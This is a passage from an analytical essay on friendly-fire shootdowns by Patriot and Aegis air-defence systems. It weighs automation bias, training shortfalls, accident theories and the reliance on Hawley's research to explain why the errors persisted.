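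Blame may matter more for what investigators choose to examine. Hawley writes that in the F/A-18 case, the Army board wanted to reprimand the battalion's tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch, because it believed the director had enough evidence at the time. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, judging a decision by information whose importance became clear only afterwards.

If Hawley is right that the director never meant to fire, the director had only the missile's flight time to notice the launch, work out its cause and come to doubt the track. The board may have been right that the evidence was available, since a surveillance aircraft had reported the jets as friendly. But a reprimand would have corrected only that director, and the next one would still have had to use the same confusing launcher procedure.

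### The Patriot and Aegis comparison

The claim that Patriot crews trusted their system too much is now commonly made by contrasting the Army with the Navy. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that the two services use similar technology in different ways. It describes the Army's approach as a "bias towards the system". The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default, and its training relied on drills.

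Kahn and colleagues describe the Navy's approach as a "bias towards the human". On an Aegis ship, several qualified sailors share the job of identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an autonomous mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues concluded that training, doctrine and staffing can make automation bias more or less likely.

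The two systems differ in ways that weaken this argument. According to the paper's own comparison, an Aegis crew can separately switch on automatic IFF queries, automatic identification and the automatic removal of false tracks, while Patriot has a single automatic identification mode. Hawley's main objection to Patriot's automation is that it is nearly all-or-none, so part of the difference between the services may come from how the systems were engineered.

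The Vincennes case is also weak evidence of a bias towards human judgement. The Navy's 1988 investigation found that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft, although Kahn and colleagues write that it identified the airliner as civilian. The crew therefore had no correct identification from the computer to overrule. They misread or misreported the airliner's altitude and transponder code.

The Gettysburg shootdown happened a month after the paper was published and further weakens the contrast. The investigators found that the crew and commanders relied too heavily on the ship's technology. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they described the crew's assumption that IFF and the Link 16 data network were working as "expectation and false belief". The Navy had warned sailors about this kind of fault more than 30 years earlier.

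The 1991 manual's advice might not have saved the jet anyway. The manual told sailors to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply to IFF. It added that if there was no time for that, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A crew following that rule with faulty IFF could easily fire on a friendly aircraft.

The comparison still correctly describes who decides to fire. In 2024 a captain made the decision with a large watch team around him, whereas Patriot's automatic mode can launch a missile without a further human decision. But the comparison does not predict which service's crews will trust their equipment too much. Leaving the decision to people guards against a computer's bad judgement, but they can still act on bad information. Kahn and colleagues partly anticipated this when they warned that neither service's approach was safe from accidents.

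Too much trust in the computer also doesn't explain why Patriot's training problems lasted. Most of the soldiers interviewed for the 2019 Army study were wary of the computer's recommendations, yet DOT&E had found operators' training inadequate in the PDB-8 test two years earlier. The Army seems to have made its crews more cautious about the computer without giving them enough skill to supervise it.

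### What theories of accidents add

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have accidents however careful their operators are. These systems are complex, so small faults can combine in ways nobody planned for. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. Perrow warned that safety devices can make matters worse by adding new interactions.

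The F/A-18 shootdown fits Perrow's normal accident theory closely, because putting the launchers on standby was a precaution that made an unintended launch possible. Hawley calls the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents, but Perrow reserved the term for failures that combined unexpectedly, and Patriot's tests had already shown that the computer misclassified tracks. The theory fits Tower 22 badly, because the crew had about four minutes and a fairly simple task. It also explains little about why organisations ignore a training report for ten years.

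Diane Vaughan, another sociologist, studied that kind of delay in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's engineers had repeatedly seen damage to the seals in shuttle booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, and stressed that the people involved were mostly following their organisation's rules.

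Her account fits the period between accidents better than Perrow's. Gettysburg's crew tolerated IFF faults for weeks, and Navy commanders in Japan got used to sending out ships with expired certifications. Patriot's testers saw misclassifications and assumed operators would catch them. But not every training problem developed gradually. The Navy replaced its officers' classroom course with computer lessons in a single reform, which its leaders regarded as modern.

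In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe asked why some organisations that do dangerous work have so few accidents. They found that these "high-reliability organisations" look hard for small failures, resist simple explanations and let the person with the most expertise decide, regardless of rank. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot units did not meet this standard, and that several organisations that did had needed to build their own subcultures, often at odds with the larger organisation around them. Such a subculture would be hard to build in a Patriot battery whose members keep moving to other jobs.

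High-reliability theory describes much of what went wrong on Gettysburg, where sailors knew about faults that never properly reached senior commanders. But researchers usually identify high-reliability organisations by their good records, which makes it difficult to tell whether these organisations' habits make them safe. Researchers often cite aircraft carrier decks as an example, yet in May 2025 the Truman lost a jet when a wire meant to stop it on landing failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command listed inadequate maintenance, low staffing, limited knowledge and insufficient training among the contributing factors. Carrier decks can apparently become unreliable because of the same shortages as any other unit.

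Chris Argyris, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished "single-loop" learning, in which an organisation corrects an error but keeps the assumptions behind it, from "double-loop" learning, in which it also questions those assumptions. After 2003 the Army taught crews about the shootdowns but largely kept its assumptions about how long operators should train and how soon they should move on. Argyris's distinction describes what changed better than the other theories do, but it cannot explain why the Army went no further. The evidence on divided authority and weak feedback is more useful for explaining that.

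When the Truman reports came out, Admiral Jim Kilby, the Navy's vice chief, said the Navy was "committed to being a learning organization". Sailors with access to the unredacted Gettysburg report can learn from it, but outsiders cannot check whether the Navy questioned its own assumptions or only corrected the most recent error.

### Can people supervise these systems at all?

All of these explanations assume that better training would have worked. A more pessimistic view is that people cannot reliably supervise a fast automated weapon, and that each promise of more training delays the redesign the weapon needs.

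Hawley came close to this position in 2017, when he wrote that reliable human supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". The machine is not good enough to work alone, but people cannot reliably step in at short notice when it fails. He expects air defence to remain in this "dangerous middle ground" for the foreseeable future.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at system design. It calls the main risks of such weapons "upstream design problems, not operator problems" and argues that the conditions for human oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service. It therefore recommends that officials examine these design choices before awarding a contract.

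Patriot's history strongly supports this view, because the Army went ahead with upgrades while most of the training issues remained unfixed. In 2007 Hawley compared Patriot with the air traffic control system that the Federal Aviation Administration tried to build in the 1990s. He argued that in both cases developers had committed themselves to a concept that performed unreliably and might be difficult and expensive to correct. The air traffic project collapsed because controllers were reluctant to accept the system and tests raised doubts about its reliability, while the Army continued to upgrade Patriot.

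Experience may not solve the problem, though the evidence is mixed. The paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss a problem that the automation had not pointed out. It also describes research on mammograms in which less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow a computer's recommendation.

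Research on Patriot operators from the 1990s, which Brooks and colleagues summarise, also supports more than one explanation. In one study, the order in which operators received information about an aircraft sometimes changed their judgement of whether it was friendly, mainly when the information conflicted. This looks like a limit of human reasoning that a better display could ease, for example by showing all the evidence together. Another study found that operators varied widely in how accurately they judged such aircraft. If some operators are much better than others at the same console, selection or training can probably help.

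The pessimistic view is stronger when people have less time. The tactical director in the F/A-18 case had only seconds to correct the mistake, and probably no course would have made a correction reliable. The Vincennes crew had several minutes, and the correct altitude was on a console in the room. On Gettysburg, people had weeks to tell one another that IFF was failing. Training could plausibly have prevented the errors in the latter two cases, or at least made them less likely.

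Crews would also still need training if the equipment were redesigned. Hawley supports heavy automation against a mass missile attack, which would overwhelm people making each decision themselves, but someone must still recognise the kind of attack and choose the right mode. His team also found that improvements to Patriot's design gave crews new things to learn. Thousands of soldiers will operate the existing equipment for years while engineers work on its replacement.

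The pessimistic view remains largely untested, because the Army never adopted the full programme that Hawley and colleagues recommended in 2006. Nobody knows how often crews with several years of coached practice would still miss a misclassified aircraft. Israeli crews trained for much longer, and Brooks and colleagues write that German crews did too. Giving American, Israeli and German crews the same difficult simulated battles would be a good test, but no such comparison is public.

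### Is the problem as persistent as it looks?

Another objection is that the public record makes the training look worse than it is. Governments order investigations when something goes wrong, and testers are supposed to find faults, so a battalion that trains its crews well may never appear in a report.

Successful engagements also get less scrutiny. By the time Gettysburg fired on the two jets, the Houthis had tried to attack the Navy more than 200 times since October 2023, according to a chart cited by Air Force Times. Many crews must have identified threats correctly under pressure in that period, so the failures were among a much larger number of decisions. The figure counts attempted attacks, not the Navy's shots, so it can't be used to calculate an error rate to compare with Patriot's record of two friendly aircraft in 11 engagements.

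Secrecy hides failures as well as successes, so there is no obvious reason to think the missing evidence is mostly favourable. The close calls of 1991 are known only from anecdotes, and DOT&E put the details of its 2018 findings on Patriot in a classified report.

A more serious weakness is that the evidence depends heavily on John Hawley. Later researchers often repeat him, which makes his account look better confirmed than it is. Brooks and colleagues based much of their Patriot chapter on his 2007 report. Kahn and colleagues end their description of Patriot with a quotation about badly trained crews that closely matches a sentence in Hawley's 2017 paper. The public also knows the Army board's harshest comments on "rote drills" largely because Hawley quoted them.

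There is evidence of training problems even without Hawley's work. The RAF board listed training among the causes of the Tornado's loss. The Defense Science Board wanted changes to the operators' training, and the Army's lessons-learned centre said some of their skills had atrophied. DOT&E then found training deficient in four operational tests. Hawley's laboratory took part in the first of these, so that finding may rest partly on his team's observations, but nothing in the public record suggests that the later ones do.

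Much of the explanation for why the problems lasted depends on Hawley's account. Without it, there is little public evidence that the Army cut Patriot training after 1991, that officials pressed evaluators to support the release of PDB-6, or that operators routinely left the console too soon. He was well placed to see these things, and the other sources don't contradict him on them, but these are the claims that most need confirmation from a second witness.

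Calling a problem "persistent" can also group different problems together. The Vincennes crew misreported correct data, while the Gettysburg crew, 36 years later, believed incorrect data. Between those shootdowns, the Navy's reviews dealt mostly with staffing, maintenance and ship handling. Both ships missed group exercises before they went into combat, but this one shared training problem is weak evidence of a single uncorrected fault. The objection is much weaker for Patriot, because DOT&E made nearly the same criticism of the same job in every operational test from 2006 to 2017.
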